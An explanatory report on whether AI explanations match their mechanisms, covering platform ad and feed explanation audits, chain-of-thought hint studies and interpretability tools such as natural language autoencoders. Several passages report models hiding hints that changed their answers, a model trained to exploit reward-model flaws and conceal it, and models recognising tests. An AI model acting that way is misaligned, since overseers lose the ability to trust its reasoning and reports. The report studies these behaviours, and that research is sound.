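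*Beyond Explanation* (2026) gives three further reasons to scrutinise algorithms more closely. First, an algorithm makes the same decision in thousands of cases. Second, nobody can cross-examine it as a lawyer would a witness. Users can question a chatbot, but its replies may not accurately describe how it reached its output. Third, algorithms' scores make exact tests possible. An applicant who scored 0.73 against a threshold of 0.80 could change one fact and rerun the system, which is impossible with a judge. A higher standard may therefore be easier to meet for machines than for people.

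One could also demand more of both humans and machines. *AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy* (2022) argues that opaque decisions threaten people's autonomy whether a human or a machine carries out the procedure. On that view, a secretive hiring committee is also a problem and doesn't excuse a secretive algorithm. The standard can remain modest, since candidates never expected an explanation of the committee members' brain activity.

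### Explanations that cannot keep up

Sarkar (2022), in *Is explainable AI a race against model complexity?*, argues that explanation may never catch up with the growth of models:

1. People can take in only so much information before an explanation overwhelms them.
2. Models are growing, and larger ones tend to perform better.
3. An explanation of a larger model's prediction therefore has to leave out more of what produced it.
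4. For a large enough model, people may not be able to expect a satisfactory explanation of every prediction.

If an explanation is always 100 words long, each word must cover a thousand times as many parameters when a model of one billion parameters is replaced with one of a trillion. This argument has the same limit as Hendrycks and Hiscott's, since a short explanation can still name the main cause. In one of Sarkar's own examples, an employee who arrives late says that the bus was cancelled, and nobody asks for an account of their brain. Erasmus and colleagues add that complexity makes an explanation harder to understand, but it is still an explanation.

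Unlike most of the other arguments, Sarkar's also applies to experts. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, learned from about 245 billion words. Sarkar calculates that 1,000 people reading eight hours a day would need nearly four years to finish them. No team, however qualified, can know everything that shaped such a model. Experts can still search the data and test the model, so they are useful even though their understanding is limited.

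Sarkar finds the situation less alarming than it sounds, because people can use a model that is unexplained or even wrong. For centuries, astronomers accurately predicted the positions of the planets with a theory of epicycles that put the Earth at the centre. But they could compare every prediction with the sky, whereas someone who follows bad advice about a medicine may find out only by getting ill. So the example best supports relying on unexplained systems where mistakes soon become visible and do little damage.

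Sarkar also notes that explanations require labour and computing power, and expects customers to prefer a cheaper or better model to a more explainable one. He observes that most technology serves mundane purposes. But as models become more general, the same model may serve both low-risk and high-risk purposes, so a company can't permanently rule out the need for explanations just because most people use its model for tasks like planning dinner.

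### Small costs, many times over

The argument from low stakes is that an explanation is worth providing only if it saves people more trouble than it causes, and a poor film suggestion causes very little trouble. Suppose a user spends five seconds reading the reason under each of 20 films, or 100 seconds an evening. If the reasons save them from one ten-minute false start every ten evenings, they save an average of 60 seconds an evening, so they would be better off ignoring the reasons and occasionally turning off a bad film.

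That calculation covers one person's evening. Suppose a change in how a service ranks videos keeps people watching for three extra minutes a day. Three minutes is too little to notice, but it adds up to about 18 hours per person over a year. The effects of a news feed can also add up if it repeatedly favours one kind of story. Sarkar mentions disinformation, damage to mental health and the destabilisation of democracy among the harms that people connect with opaque feeds, but does not assess how much recommenders contribute to them.

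The operator's interests may also differ from the user's. The film service's bonus for its own film C harmed each user very little, but with ten million users the service can shift a great many viewings to its own films. No user would learn of the bonus from the label "because you watched X1". Sarkar imagines a more worrying version, in which a future model learns to adapt its explanations to keep users engaged.

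More labels of that kind would not help. *Transparency As Design Publicity* (Loi, Ferrario and Viganò, 2019) proposes explaining a system as a product that somebody built to serve particular goals, and measuring how well it achieves them. The film service might state that it ranks films by how likely people are to finish them and favours its own. Users could understand that without knowing about embeddings, but they would need someone with access to the system to confirm that it was true.

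### Who has to understand what

The six arguments have different consequences for the two claims.

| Argument | Do users need to understand? | Does someone competent need to understand for them? |
|---|---|---|
| Krishnan: pursue the ends | Not where tests achieve the end, though they may need reasons to contest a decision | Someone has to run the tests, often without knowing the mechanism |
| London: rely on trials | No | Someone has to know which tasks the trials covered |
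| Robbins: the catch-22 | Not for control, unless they operate the system themselves | Yes, for harmful decisions |
| Zerilli and colleagues: the double standard | They need ordinary reasons, not the mechanism | Sometimes, as when a system malfunctions |
| Sarkar: model size | Not for every prediction | Desirable, but experts face limits too |
| Low stakes | Not for a single trivial output | Yes, if small effects accumulate |

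Developers may be unable to write explanations that users can follow, even where users are entitled to them. In an experiment in *Policy alone is probably not the solution* (2025), developers wrote explanations for end users. The researchers judged 88% of the solutions likely to be incomprehensible to people without expertise in machine learning, though they based this figure on their own judgement and not on a test of real users. Some solutions contained unlabelled charts or terms such as "confusion matrix". *Beyond Explanation* suggests that in high-risk domains, licensed representatives should test systems on people's behalf, without the company having to disclose its model. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026) opposes technical explanations for consumers but maintains that a person refused credit should still receive a rationale. A representative could discover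 that one application led to the refusal, but would still have to ask the person whether they had made it.

For a film recommender, the first claim is weak. Users can judge a suggestion by watching ten minutes of the film, and it matters little if they never learn why it appeared. The second claim is stronger. London's comparison with medicine would not exempt the service from scrutiny, because a drug trial measures something patients care about. If a film service tests its recommender by counting the hours people watch, it doesn't find out whether they are glad they watched. Someone without a stake in those hours has to ask what the system is designed to do and who benefits.

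Medical advice from a chatbot is a harder case. Suppose a woman asks whether she can take ibuprofen for a sore back, and the chatbot replies that a few days should be fine because she takes no other medicines. But she takes tablets for high blood pressure, which she didn't mention. Ibuprofen can make some of these less effective and strain the kidneys. The chatbot's reason lets her see that the advice depends on a false assumption, which she would have missed if it had only answered "yes". She doesn't need to know how the model works, and the reason helps her even if the model made it up after producing its answer.

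She may still need two kinds of expert. A pharmacist can tell her whether ibuprofen is safe with her tablets without knowing anything about language models, but sees only this one answer. People who study the chatbot could ask it thousands of similar questions and might find that it regularly fails to ask about other medicines. They could then get the company to correct it, which would protect users who never consult a pharmacist.

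London's argument supports relying on a chatbot less strongly than it supports relying on a drug. A drug trial tests a fixed substance for a particular use, whereas users can ask a chatbot anything and the company may replace the model next month. Under London's rule, good results on questions about headaches would not justify relying on the chatbot for questions about drug interactions.

Robbins's argument also changes when there is no doctor. He intends explanations for the person using the system, whom he expects to know the subject, and notes that this may also be the person affected. The woman with the sore back is both the user and the person affected. She has to decide whether to accept the advice, but she lacks a physician's training to judge the reasons for it.

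## Whether the reasons people are given match the mechanism

The woman with the sore back can read the chatbot's reason, but neither she nor an expert can tell from the wording whether it influenced the advice. A true reason and an invented one can use identical words. Telling them apart requires knowing what caused the output, and nobody knows all the causes of a large network's output. Researchers work around this by introducing a cause themselves.

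A stated reason can leave out something that affected the output or name something that did not. Many tests detect only one of these failures.

### Planting a cause

The usual test for language models has four steps:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a particular wrong answer, such as a professor's opinion that the answer is C.
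3. If the answer changes to C, count the hint as a cause.
4. Read the reasoning that came with the new answer and check whether it mentions relying on the hint.

The result is a *faithfulness rate*:

rate = cases where the hint changed the answer and the reasoning acknowledges it ÷ all cases where the hint changed the answer

In a hypothetical test, a model answers 200 questions. The professor's opinion changes 60 of its answers to C, and in 36 of those cases the reasoning mentions relying on the professor. The rate excludes the other 140 questions, so it is 36 ÷ 60, or 60%.

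The acknowledgement rate does not show how often a model misleads people. This model changed its answer without acknowledging the hint on 24 of 200 questions. A second model might change only 10 answers and acknowledge the hint in 2 of them. Its rate would be just 20%, but it would have changed only 8 answers without acknowledging the hint.

Step 3 can also go wrong, because adding almost any sentence to a question may change a few answers. If that happened on 9 of the 200 questions and the new answers were spread evenly over the three other options, about 3 would land on C by chance. Excluding those 3, because there was no influence to acknowledge, would raise the first model's rate only to 63% (36 ÷ 57), but the second model's from 20% to 29% (2 ÷ 7). This is a reason to view low rates based on few cases with some suspicion.

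A company can run the same kind of test on its recommender by deleting the film named in "because you watched X" from the viewer's history and recomputing the recommendations. Outsiders can't rerun a platform's system, so they create accounts or buy advertisements and compare what they did with the reasons the platform gives.

### Advertisements with a known target

People who buy an ad know whom they asked the platform to reach, so they can check the platform's explanation of why someone saw it. Andreou, Venkatadri and colleagues (2018) did this for Facebook's "Why am I seeing this?" button in *Investigating Ad Transparency Mechanisms in Social Media*. They built a browser extension that recorded the ads people saw and Facebook's explanations for them, and collected 26,173 ads from 35 users. They then bought ads aimed at the same users and compared Facebook's explanations with the criteria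 they had chosen.

Facebook named at most one attribute, even when the researchers had used several to select people. It chose based on the type of attribute and how many users had it, preferring common ones. Suppose an advertiser targets people interested in both football and treatments for depression. Facebook would probably tell those people only about the football. That would be true, since the advertiser did require an interest in football, but it would leave out the criterion they would most want to know about. Andreou and colleagues warn that a malicious advertiser could add a common attribute to hide another one. According to Quartz's *Why am I seeing this ad explanations on Facebook are incomplete*, Facebook replied that it aims to catch such advertisers when it reviews ads before publication.

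Facebook's explanations also suggested that the advertiser "may" have chosen attributes that the researchers had never specified. For example, Quartz reports that Facebook mentioned location even when the researchers had not selected one. Such statements are hard to call false because of the word "may", but they would still mislead readers about what the advertiser had asked for.

A complete list of the advertiser's criteria would still explain only why somebody was eligible to see the ad. Which eligible ad they see also depends on an auction, and therefore on what other advertisers bid at that moment. Andreou and colleagues left the auction for later work. They also point out that a full explanation could overwhelm users, and that the right amount of detail depends on the explanation's purpose. A regulator checking for discrimination might need every attribute, while a curious user might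 not.

More recently, *A Year Under the DSA* (Benzaamia, El fraihi and colleagues, 2026) examined 48,511 explanations that users in Germany received on four platforms, in notices now required by European law. The Facebook data went back to 2017, and the rest came from September 2024 to March 2025. The researchers counted an explanation as precise if it gave actual values, such as "aged 18–24", and as broad if it only mentioned something like "your activity". About 99% of explanations on Facebook and Instagram were precise, compared with 77% on X and about 1% on YouTube.

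A precise reason can still be wrong, so the researchers separately tested the accuracy of YouTube's explanations. They created four new profiles. One was not logged in, one had personalised ads switched off, one had personalised ads on but search history off, and one had both on. From each profile, they searched for things like "Rent a car" and "Online Banking". Across 60 searches, 11 ads appeared on all four profiles. YouTube listed search terms as a reason for the profile with both settings on. For the other three, it listed only the time of day and general location.

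If the searches brought the ads to all four profiles, YouTube left out an important cause for three of them, including the one that had turned personalisation off. The evidence would be firmer if a fifth profile had made no searches, because if it had received the same ads, time and location might have been enough to explain them. The sample of eleven ads is also small. Still, YouTube named the search terms as a reason for one profile, and it would be odd if the same searches had mattered only for that profile.

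The public records that platforms keep for auditors are also an unreliable check. Benzaamia and colleagues bought a YouTube campaign in which they specified only a country, France, and let Google's software find the audience. Google's public record also listed demographic information and contextual signals, and presented them as the advertiser's choices. Either Google's software had added these criteria or nobody had used them. The researchers also found that X had told a user that an ad was for people interested in data centers, while the public record for the ad listed keywords such as "laptop computers". They couldn't tell which account was wrong.

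Facebook's ad explanations have become clearer about who decided what, but less specific. Between 2017 and 2019 they mostly gave the advertiser's criteria, such as age and city. After a redesign that began in 2023, Facebook separated those criteria from its own inferences, but it dropped details such as employers and education, and summarised people's interests as broad topics. Benzaamia and colleagues link the loss of detail to the fact that algorithms now do more of the selecting. Facebook could simply repeat a criterion that an advertiser had picked, such as "lives in Berlin", but there may be no short criterion to repeat when software has combined thousands of weak signals.

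### The comments nobody wrote

TikTok provides the clearest example of fabrication. In *Auditing Algorithmic Explanations of Social Media Feeds*, Mousavi, Gummadi and Zannettou (2024) ran automated accounts and compared TikTok's explanations with what each account had done. One account never commented on anything, yet the explanations for 34% of the videos TikTok recommended to it included "You commented on similar videos".

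This reason is clearly false, even without seeing inside TikTok's recommender, because a comment that does not exist can't have caused anything. The audit doesn't show how the error arose. The software that writes the explanations may work separately from the software that ranks the videos, and may match videos to a stock of ready-made sentences.

TikTok also always included generic reasons, such as the video's popularity in the user's country. These may well be true, but they can't explain why TikTok showed the user this video rather than another popular one.

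Sheh and Monteath argue that some users don't need the true reason. When a service robot does something surprising, they think it may be better to give an explanation the person will understand and accept, as long as it fits the behaviour people are likely to see. They would still require an account of the real decision process for investigating faults and checking legal compliance. Their approach is sensible for a robot that takes an odd route around a building, but less convincing for a feed that users want to change, because a false reason sends them to the wrong remedy. An audit summarised in *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) found that watching a video influenced the feed as strongly as liking it. A user who thought comments shaped the feed might stop commenting but keep watching the videos they wanted to avoid.

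People can sometimes catch a fabrication of this kind because they know whether they comment on videos, but they have no similar way to notice that a platform left out their viewing time.

The 34% figure may not describe TikTok today. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* found that researchers often could not reproduce audits of the platform, and that the findings tended to hold only for a short time. *When 'For You' Isn't For You* (2026) compared the controls TikTok offers over its feed by cloning an automated account after an initial period of use, so that several copies started from the same history. This method could make future audits more informative by allowing something close to a counterfactual test of explanations on a live platform. One copy could comment on a cookery video while another only scrolled past it, and researchers could see whether the recommendations and the stated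 reasons changed together.

### Reasons written by a language model

A platform that gives reasons in ready-made sentences can be wrong in only a limited number of ways, whereas a language model can write any reason and adapt it to the reader. *Mitigating Misleadingness in LLM-Generated Natural Language Explanations for Recommender Systems* (Maes, Michiels and Smets, 2025) separates two requirements for such texts: *factuality*, which means making no false statements, and *faithfulness*, defined much as in this report.

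Maes and colleagues use two hypothetical recommendations of *The Bourne Identity* to illustrate the difference between an explanation that gets the facts wrong and one that doesn't match how the system works. The first tells a fan of *Casino Royale* that the new film "is also in Paris", but *Casino Royale* is not set there. The second tells a fan of James Bond and *Mission Impossible* that *The Bourne Identity* is an action film with a spy as its protagonist, like the films they prefer. That is true, but the recommender works only from what people with similar tastes liked, so the spy played no direct part in the recommendation. For that system, they suggest telling the user that people who liked James Bond and *Mission Impossible* also liked this film.

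Two counterfactual tests would separate the true part of the unfaithful explanation from the false part. If the service deletes the Bond films from the user's history and *The Bourne Identity* disappears from the list, the Bond films were a cause. If it relabels *The Bourne Identity* as a cookery programme in the catalogue, the recommendation will stay the same, because the recommender never reads the catalogue. The spy may still be why the same people watched all these films, and knowing about the spy may help the user choose. The explanation describes the film accurately, but it could mislead users into thinking that the service analyses plots.

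Maes and colleagues allow a faithful explanation to leave out inessential information. They mention measuring faithfulness by the overlap between the inputs that influenced the recommendation and those the explanation relies on. In the invented film service, an explanation that names X1 and X2 would cover (0.300 + 0.247) ÷ 0.74, or 74% of film A's score, and one that names only X3 would cover 26%. But removing X3 raised A's score, so even that 26% is questionable. Any such measure depends on what its designer counts as a cause.

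Few researchers have studied the reasons language models give for recommendations, so it is hard to say how often those reasons are false. *On explaining recommendations with Large Language Models* (2025), a review of research published between November 2022 and November 2024, found that only six of 232 articles used a language model to write explanations of recommendations. The review concludes that these models tend to justify why a recommendation might make sense to the user, rather than analyse how the algorithm arrived at it. In one study, 97 participants preferred a language model's explanations to simpler ones and liked their detail and creativity. In another, researchers rewrote more than 2,000 explanations for films and judged the results by qualities such as persuasiveness and trust. Both studies measured whether the explanations were plausible, but neither tested whether they matched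 how the algorithm made its recommendations.

### What models write after a hint

Researchers have tested the faithfulness itself of chatbots' stated reasons, mostly by planting hints in prompts. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) traces the method to a 2023 study by Turpin and colleagues. They added biasing features, such as an answer attributed to an expert, and found that these swayed the models' answers although the chains of thought never mentioned them.

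In 2025, Anthropic applied the method to *reasoning models*, which are trained to write a long chain of thought before answering. According to Young, *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* found that when a hint changed a model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. The chains that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, which suggests that the models weren't omitting it just to be brief. When further training led models to exploit hints more, they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

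Young then tested 12 models with public weights on 498 questions, using six kinds of hint. The five kinds that added text to the question changed the answer to the hinted one in 10,276 cases, roughly a third of the attempts. Claude Sonnet 4 read each chain of thought and judged whether the answer in it depended on the hint. By this measure, the chains were faithful in 69.7% of cases. The models ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and size explained very little of the variation. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B came second with 84.9%, although it uses far fewer parameters per token than the DeepSeek model.

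These figures are not good evidence of progress since 2025, because DeepSeek-R1 scored 39% in one study and 74.8% in the other. To explain the gap, Young suggests that his hints were more explicit, that his judge applied a broader standard, and that the provider may have updated the model between the studies.

His study also shows how much the results depend on who or what classifies the cases. He classified the same cases a second time by searching the chains for keywords, such as references to a professor, and having a panel of three language models judge the unclear ones.

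| Hint | Faithful according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Faithful according to keywords and panel |
|---|---|---|
| The model supposedly gave this answer before | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's metadata contains this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone took this answer from the key without permission | 79.4% | 88.4% |
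| All five | 69.7% | 82.6% |

The two methods disagree most about the hint that gives a professor's opinion. If a chain of thought mentions the opinion, proposes to check it, and then argues for the same answer on other grounds, a keyword search counts it as faithful because it mentions the professor. A judge checking whether the answer depends on the hint may not, because the chain presents the answer as the result of independent reasoning. Young compared the methods with each other but not with labels assigned by people, so we can't tell from the study which is more accurate. The overall figure also depends on the mixture of hints. The last two hints accounted for 59% of the cases, and if all five counted equally, Claude's figure would fall from 69.7% to 63%.

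Both methods did find that the models usually mentioned hints that involved breaking rules. According to Claude, they least often mentioned hints that cited a previous answer or an expert's opinion. Those hints most resemble ordinary conversation, in which people often tell a chatbot what their doctor thinks or remind it of what it said before.

Many users never read the chain of thought, and some companies don't show it, so Young also searched the final answers for keywords. On average, the models mentioned the hint in about 87.5% of their chains of thought but in only 28.6% of their final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. He interprets the gap as suppression. A simpler explanation for some of it may be that final answers to multiple-choice questions can be very short and give no reasons. Either way, someone who reads only the final answer is unlikely to learn about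 the hint.

Anyone can download these models, and the newest date from early 2026. Commercial models may behave differently, though not necessarily better. In Anthropic's 2025 tests, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints less often than DeepSeek-R1, whose weights are public.

### How much an unmentioned hint proves

Defenders of chains of thought can object that omitting a hint does not make the stated reason false. The professor's opinion may have led the model to examine C more closely and produce an argument that then led it to choose C. The chain would be incomplete, but as harmlessly as most human explanations are. The hint tests cannot distinguish this from a case where the model chose C first and then wrote an argument to fit.

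The omission harms the user either way. The model had not chosen C without the hint, so the argument was not enough by itself. In Young's tests, the hinted answer was also always wrong according to the answer key, so the argument for it was nearly always flawed. If the model had mentioned the professor, the reader would have known where to be suspicious.

The objection is stronger when a hint is correct. Young cites a study of 445 logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time and helpful ones less than 2% of the time. A model given a good hint can write out a solution that is valid whether or not it mentions the hint. The reader would only overestimate what the model can do unaided. But the result also means that a chain of thought can seem careful to disclose suspicious influences while leaving out innocent-looking ones.

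Another objection is that hint tests are artificial, since few people paste answer keys into their questions. But Young mentions work by Arcuschin and colleagues, who found that chains of thought are also frequently unfaithful without planted hints. Hint tests may even make models' explanations look more faithful than they usually are. A model can easily repeat a professor's opinion that is stated in the prompt, but it may be unable to describe an influence that appears nowhere in the prompt, such as a slight preference for phone contracts without a set-up fee.

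The most promising reply is that chains of thought are more faithful when the task requires them. A model can often answer a multiple-choice question from memory, so the chain may contribute little, but the result of a long calculation depends partly on the written steps. Lanham and colleagues, whose experiments Young summarises, cut chains of thought short or inserted mistakes and checked whether the answer changed. They found that the answer depended on the chain considerably more in some tasks than in others. This fits the finding by Gurnee and colleagues that losing its J-space impaired Claude less when it wrote out its steps.

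A chain of reasoning can omit something that influenced the answer, even when the answer depends on every step. Suppose the user choosing between the two phone contracts mentions disliking set-up fees but doesn't say how long they will keep the phone. The chatbot compares the costs over one year and finds that the contract without a fee is cheaper, though the other would be cheaper over two years. The sums are right and the answer depends on them, but the user's remark may have influenced which period the chatbot chose. Lyu and colleagues proposed having the model translate a question into a computer program and then running the program, so that it is clear how the answer follows. Their method would guarantee the arithmetic here, but it wouldn't show why the program covered 12 months.

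Baker and colleagues, again in Young's summary, argue that a chain of thought can be useful for monitoring a model even if it isn't strictly faithful. This is more reassuring for companies than for users. If a company reads 1,000 chains in which a hint changed the answer, and finds the hint mentioned in about 700, it will discover the problem. A user who receives one of the other 300 has no other chain to compare it with.

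Users can do some testing themselves, however. The chatbot told the woman with the sore back that ibuprofen should be fine because she takes no other medicines. She can ask the same question in a new conversation, adding that she takes tablets for high blood pressure. If the advice changes, her other medicines probably did affect it. If it doesn't, the stated reason probably didn't produce the advice, and she should ask a pharmacist. Chatbots pick some of their words at random, so one changed answer could be chance, and she may need to repeat the question a few times.

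## Whether reading the mechanism tells more than watching behaviour

Users and experts can both test a chatbot's reasons by changing a question and asking again, without looking at the model's activations. Interpretability can help people who never see a system's internals only if experts learn something from it that they could not learn from such tests, or would learn much more slowly.

### Turning activations into sentences

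Attribution graphs and sparse autoencoders leave specialists with a lot to interpret. A *natural language autoencoder* (NLA) describes activations in English sentences instead. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, present the method, which they developed at Anthropic. It uses three copies of a language model:

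1. The *target* is the model under study. Its weights stay fixed, and the researchers record its activations at one layer while it processes text.
2. The *verbalizer* receives one of these activations in place of a word and writes a description of it.
3. The *reconstructor* receives only the description and tries to rebuild the activation.

Training aims to make this error small:

error = average of ‖h − R(z)‖²

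Here *h* is the original activation, *z* is the description and R(z) is the rebuilt activation. Training rewards the verbalizer for descriptions that lead to small errors, and adjusts the reconstructor to rebuild activations more accurately. The researchers convert the error into a score, where 0 is as accurate as always guessing the average activation and 1 is a perfect reconstruction. If guessing the average gives an error of 1.0 and the reconstructions give 0.3, the score is 1 − 0.3 ÷ 1.0 = 0.7. Anthropic's NLAs reached 0.6 to 0.8.

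A verbalizer that has never received an activation produces nonsense, so the researchers first trained it and the reconstructor on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5. They had asked Opus to read a passage and imagine what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end. The descriptions may therefore reflect some of Opus's guesses about how language models work, and the researchers acknowledge that this step introduces unknown biases.

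The method has helped researchers find the cause of a real fault. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian. In one such conversation, the descriptions mentioned Russian at a point in the user's message before the word "vodka", the most obvious cue. The researchers suspected faulty training data and found examples that paired a prompt translated into English with a reply still in the original language. Anyone could see that the model had answered in Russian, but the descriptions suggested where to look for the cause.

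### What a good reconstruction proves

The researchers warn that training "does not explicitly incentivize NLA explanations to be interpretable or faithful". Suppose a model had only two activations, one for questions about medicines and one for questions about buses. The verbalizer could write "Paris" for medicines and "Rome" for buses, and the reconstructor could learn which activation goes with which city. The reconstruction error would then be zero, even though both descriptions would be false.

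Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, make this objection in general terms. Rebuilding an activation from a text shows that the text contains enough information to identify the activation, but not that it describes the activation correctly. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites Chalnev, who independently developed a similar method. Chalnev's descriptions were enough to pick the right activation out of 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. Yet simple linear classifiers classified the same activations better than Chalnev's system did.

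Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether their verbalizer's descriptions used a private code. They paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled the points and translated the text into French, and the reconstructions got only slightly worse. The reconstructor therefore seems to rely mostly on the ordinary meaning of the text.

The descriptions still contain many false statements. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle the passage never mentioned. Statements about the general theme were more reliable than those about details. The share of false statements stayed roughly the same throughout training, although the reconstructions improved. On average, deleting a true statement damaged the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to show whether any particular statement was true.

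Researchers can check statements about a passage by reading it. They can't check statements about what the model is planning or suspects this way, so they look for themes that recur at neighbouring tokens and confirm them by other methods. In one test, Opus 4.6 was about to end a rhyming couplet with "rabbit", and the description of its activations mentioned rabbits. The researchers rewrote the description to mention a mouse, rebuilt an activation from each version and added the difference to the model's activations. The intervention worked about half the time, and the line then usually ended in "mouse" or "house".

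Even a true description of an activation may not explain the model's output. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) judges whether each statement is true of the activation, separately from whether it describes what the model goes on to compute. An activation may represent Russian without causing the model to reply in Russian.

### Auditing a model with a hidden motive

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested whether NLAs help an investigator. They investigated a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that researchers had trained to exploit flaws in *reward models*, the systems that score a model's answers during training. The training data included documents about an invented Oxford study that listed 52 such flaws, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of them and to hide that it was doing so.

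The auditor was an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6. It could always question the target, and in different versions of the test it could also use an NLA or a sparse autoencoder, or search the training data. It succeeded if it discovered the motive behind the odd behaviours. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that auditors with an NLA but no access to the training data succeeded between 12% and 15% of the time. Auditors without an NLA succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical success, the auditor got the target to put chocolate in a recipe, applied the NLA to the reply and found descriptions that mentioned known biases of reward models.

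This is good evidence that activations can reveal something that conversation rarely does. But at least 85% of the audits still failed. When the auditor could search the documents from the first stage of training, searching alone worked well and the NLA added nothing. The NLA also did not significantly increase the number of odd behaviours that auditors found.

The result also depended on the choice of layer. The researchers used a layer where earlier work had found a feature for reward-model bias, and an NLA trained on a later layer produced no mention of reward models. Someone auditing an unfamiliar model would not know which layer to pick.

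Activations might also show when a behavioural test is misleading. If a model acts differently when it detects a test, good behaviour in the test is weak evidence that it will behave well in ordinary use. Anthropic reports that NLA descriptions indicated awareness of being tested on 26% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks, compared with less than 1% of ordinary conversations. The researchers counted a transcript if the description of any of 50 randomly chosen tokens indicated this awareness. They think the figures are useful for comparing tests, but not for estimating how strongly a model suspects it is being tested. In a test of whether Claude would blackmail an engineer, the model's written reasoning revealed its suspicion more often than the NLA did, apparently because the 50 tokens usually missed the relevant passage.

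### Whether the text would have been enough

Many studies of NLAs don't compare them with reading the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that a language model with the full input would probably do well on all five of the tasks they used to track training. Bazzani and Mossing made the comparison in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), using Qwen3-8B, a small open model. They asked it to infer a blogger's age group, the period of a book, or the native language of someone writing in English. With almost every wording of the question, Qwen was more accurate when it read NLA descriptions of its own activations than when it read the document. Its activations therefore contained information that it could not report from the text. But Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate from the text alone, so an expert with access to a stronger model would not have needed the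 activations.

Bazzani and Mossing also tested whether descriptions reveal what caused an answer. They gave Qwen 30 multiple-choice questions with a black square beside the correct option, then one with the square beside a wrong option. If Qwen answered the last question wrongly, they removed the misleading square to see whether the answer changed. They then had a second language model infer from the NLA description whether it had changed. The second model's accuracy improved early in the NLA's training but not afterwards. Several changes to the method improved most of the other results but not this one. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that activations may contain little information about what a model would have done in other circumstances.

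### Predicting the effect of an edit

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, tested on a much larger scale whether reading activations helps to predict behaviour. They did not plant a hint or a motive. Instead, their procedure, called CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), looks for puzzling behaviour in response to real users' prompts:

1. Collect 30 responses from the target model to each of tens of thousands of prompts.
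2. Have another model read the responses and pick out unexpected behaviour.
3. Run 5 to 15 counterfactual experiments on each behaviour. Each experiment edits the prompt, collects new responses and measures how much more or less often the behaviour occurs.
4. Have an independent judge, also a language model, score how well the experiments support the proposed explanation.

In one case, Google's open model Gemma 3 gave the wrong output range for a short function that generates random numbers. Its answer for `randomNum(10, 2)` was 2 to 9, but the code returns values from 2 to 11. Gemma made this mistake in 26 of 30 responses when the function's two parameters were named `max` and `min`, but in only 1 of 30 when they were named `a` and `b`. The misleading names were therefore an important cause of the error, and nobody had to look inside the model to discover this.

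The experiments also provided questions with known answers, in the form of proposals that a particular edit would change a behaviour. The researchers counted a proposal as true if the edit had changed the behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and as false if the change was no more than 15. Renaming Gemma's parameters reduced the error by 83 points, so that proposal is true. If renaming the function had reduced the errors by only 7 points, that proposal would have been false. The false proposals were not easy to dismiss, because the investigating model had selected each one as promising enough to test.

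Claude Opus 4.8 then read a transcript and a proposed edit, and estimated the probability that the edit would change the behaviour. In some versions of the test, it could also use a tool up to five times to read the target's activations.

| Tool | What the predictor received |
|---|---|
| None | Only the transcript and the proposed edit |
| Activation oracle | Answers to its own questions about the activations in a chosen passage |
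| Natural language autoencoder | Descriptions of the activations at up to 32 positions per request |
| Sparse autoencoder | The 15 most active features at each of up to 32 positions per request, with a description of each feature |

None of the tools led to better predictions than reading the transcript alone. The target models were Gemma 3 and Qwen3-8B, and the result was the same when GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro made the predictions. The tools still didn't help when the researchers varied the number of requests and positions, rewrote the instructions by hand, and had Claude Fable 5 search overnight for better ways to use each tool. Much of the team works at Anthropic, which uses such tools in its own safety assessments, so the team had little reason to want this result.

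The predictor did use the tools, and they sometimes helped. For Gemma's coding mistake, an NLA description indicated that the model was "likely generating a random integer between min and max", which helped the predictor identify the parameter names as the cause. But in other cases the output missed the relevant information or misled the predictor, which cancelled out the gains. The descriptions nearly always mentioned both the feature of the prompt and the behaviour, but the predictor could already see these in the transcript. It needed to know whether the feature caused the behaviour. For edits that changed the behaviour, the NLA output stated such a link in only 0.6% of cases.

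Karvonen and colleagues give several reasons not to conclude that the tools are useless. Most of the behaviours were fairly simple, such as coding mistakes and unusual choices in stories. A more elaborate behaviour, such as writing code to deceive a grader, may have a clearer representation in the activations. Safety assessments also often concern what a model represented at the time, such as whether it registered that it was concealing something, rather than what it would have done with a different prompt. Finally, anyone who can run a model can see what an edit does by trying it, whereas the tools are mainly for cases where no such direct check is available.

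Karvonen and colleagues do not find these caveats entirely reassuring. A statement that a model regarded its shortcut as legitimate is comforting mainly because it suggests that the model would not have taken the shortcut otherwise, which is again a causal claim. The tools' failure on simple behaviours is also a poor sign for complicated ones. Karvonen and colleagues therefore recommend treating causal claims from these tools only as "suggestive evidence" until experiments support them. They add that most case studies in published safety assessments lack a comparison with what someone could conclude from the transcript alone.

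The result does not extend to methods that change a model's activations. The researchers let the predictor read activations but not change them, since a predictor that could intervene might run the experiment it was supposed to predict. The test therefore excludes methods like the one Lindsey and colleagues used when they suppressed features to study how Claude added 36 and 59. Also, Opus 4.8 is far more capable than Gemma 3 or Qwen3-8B. Reading activations may be more useful when no available observer is much stronger than the model under study.

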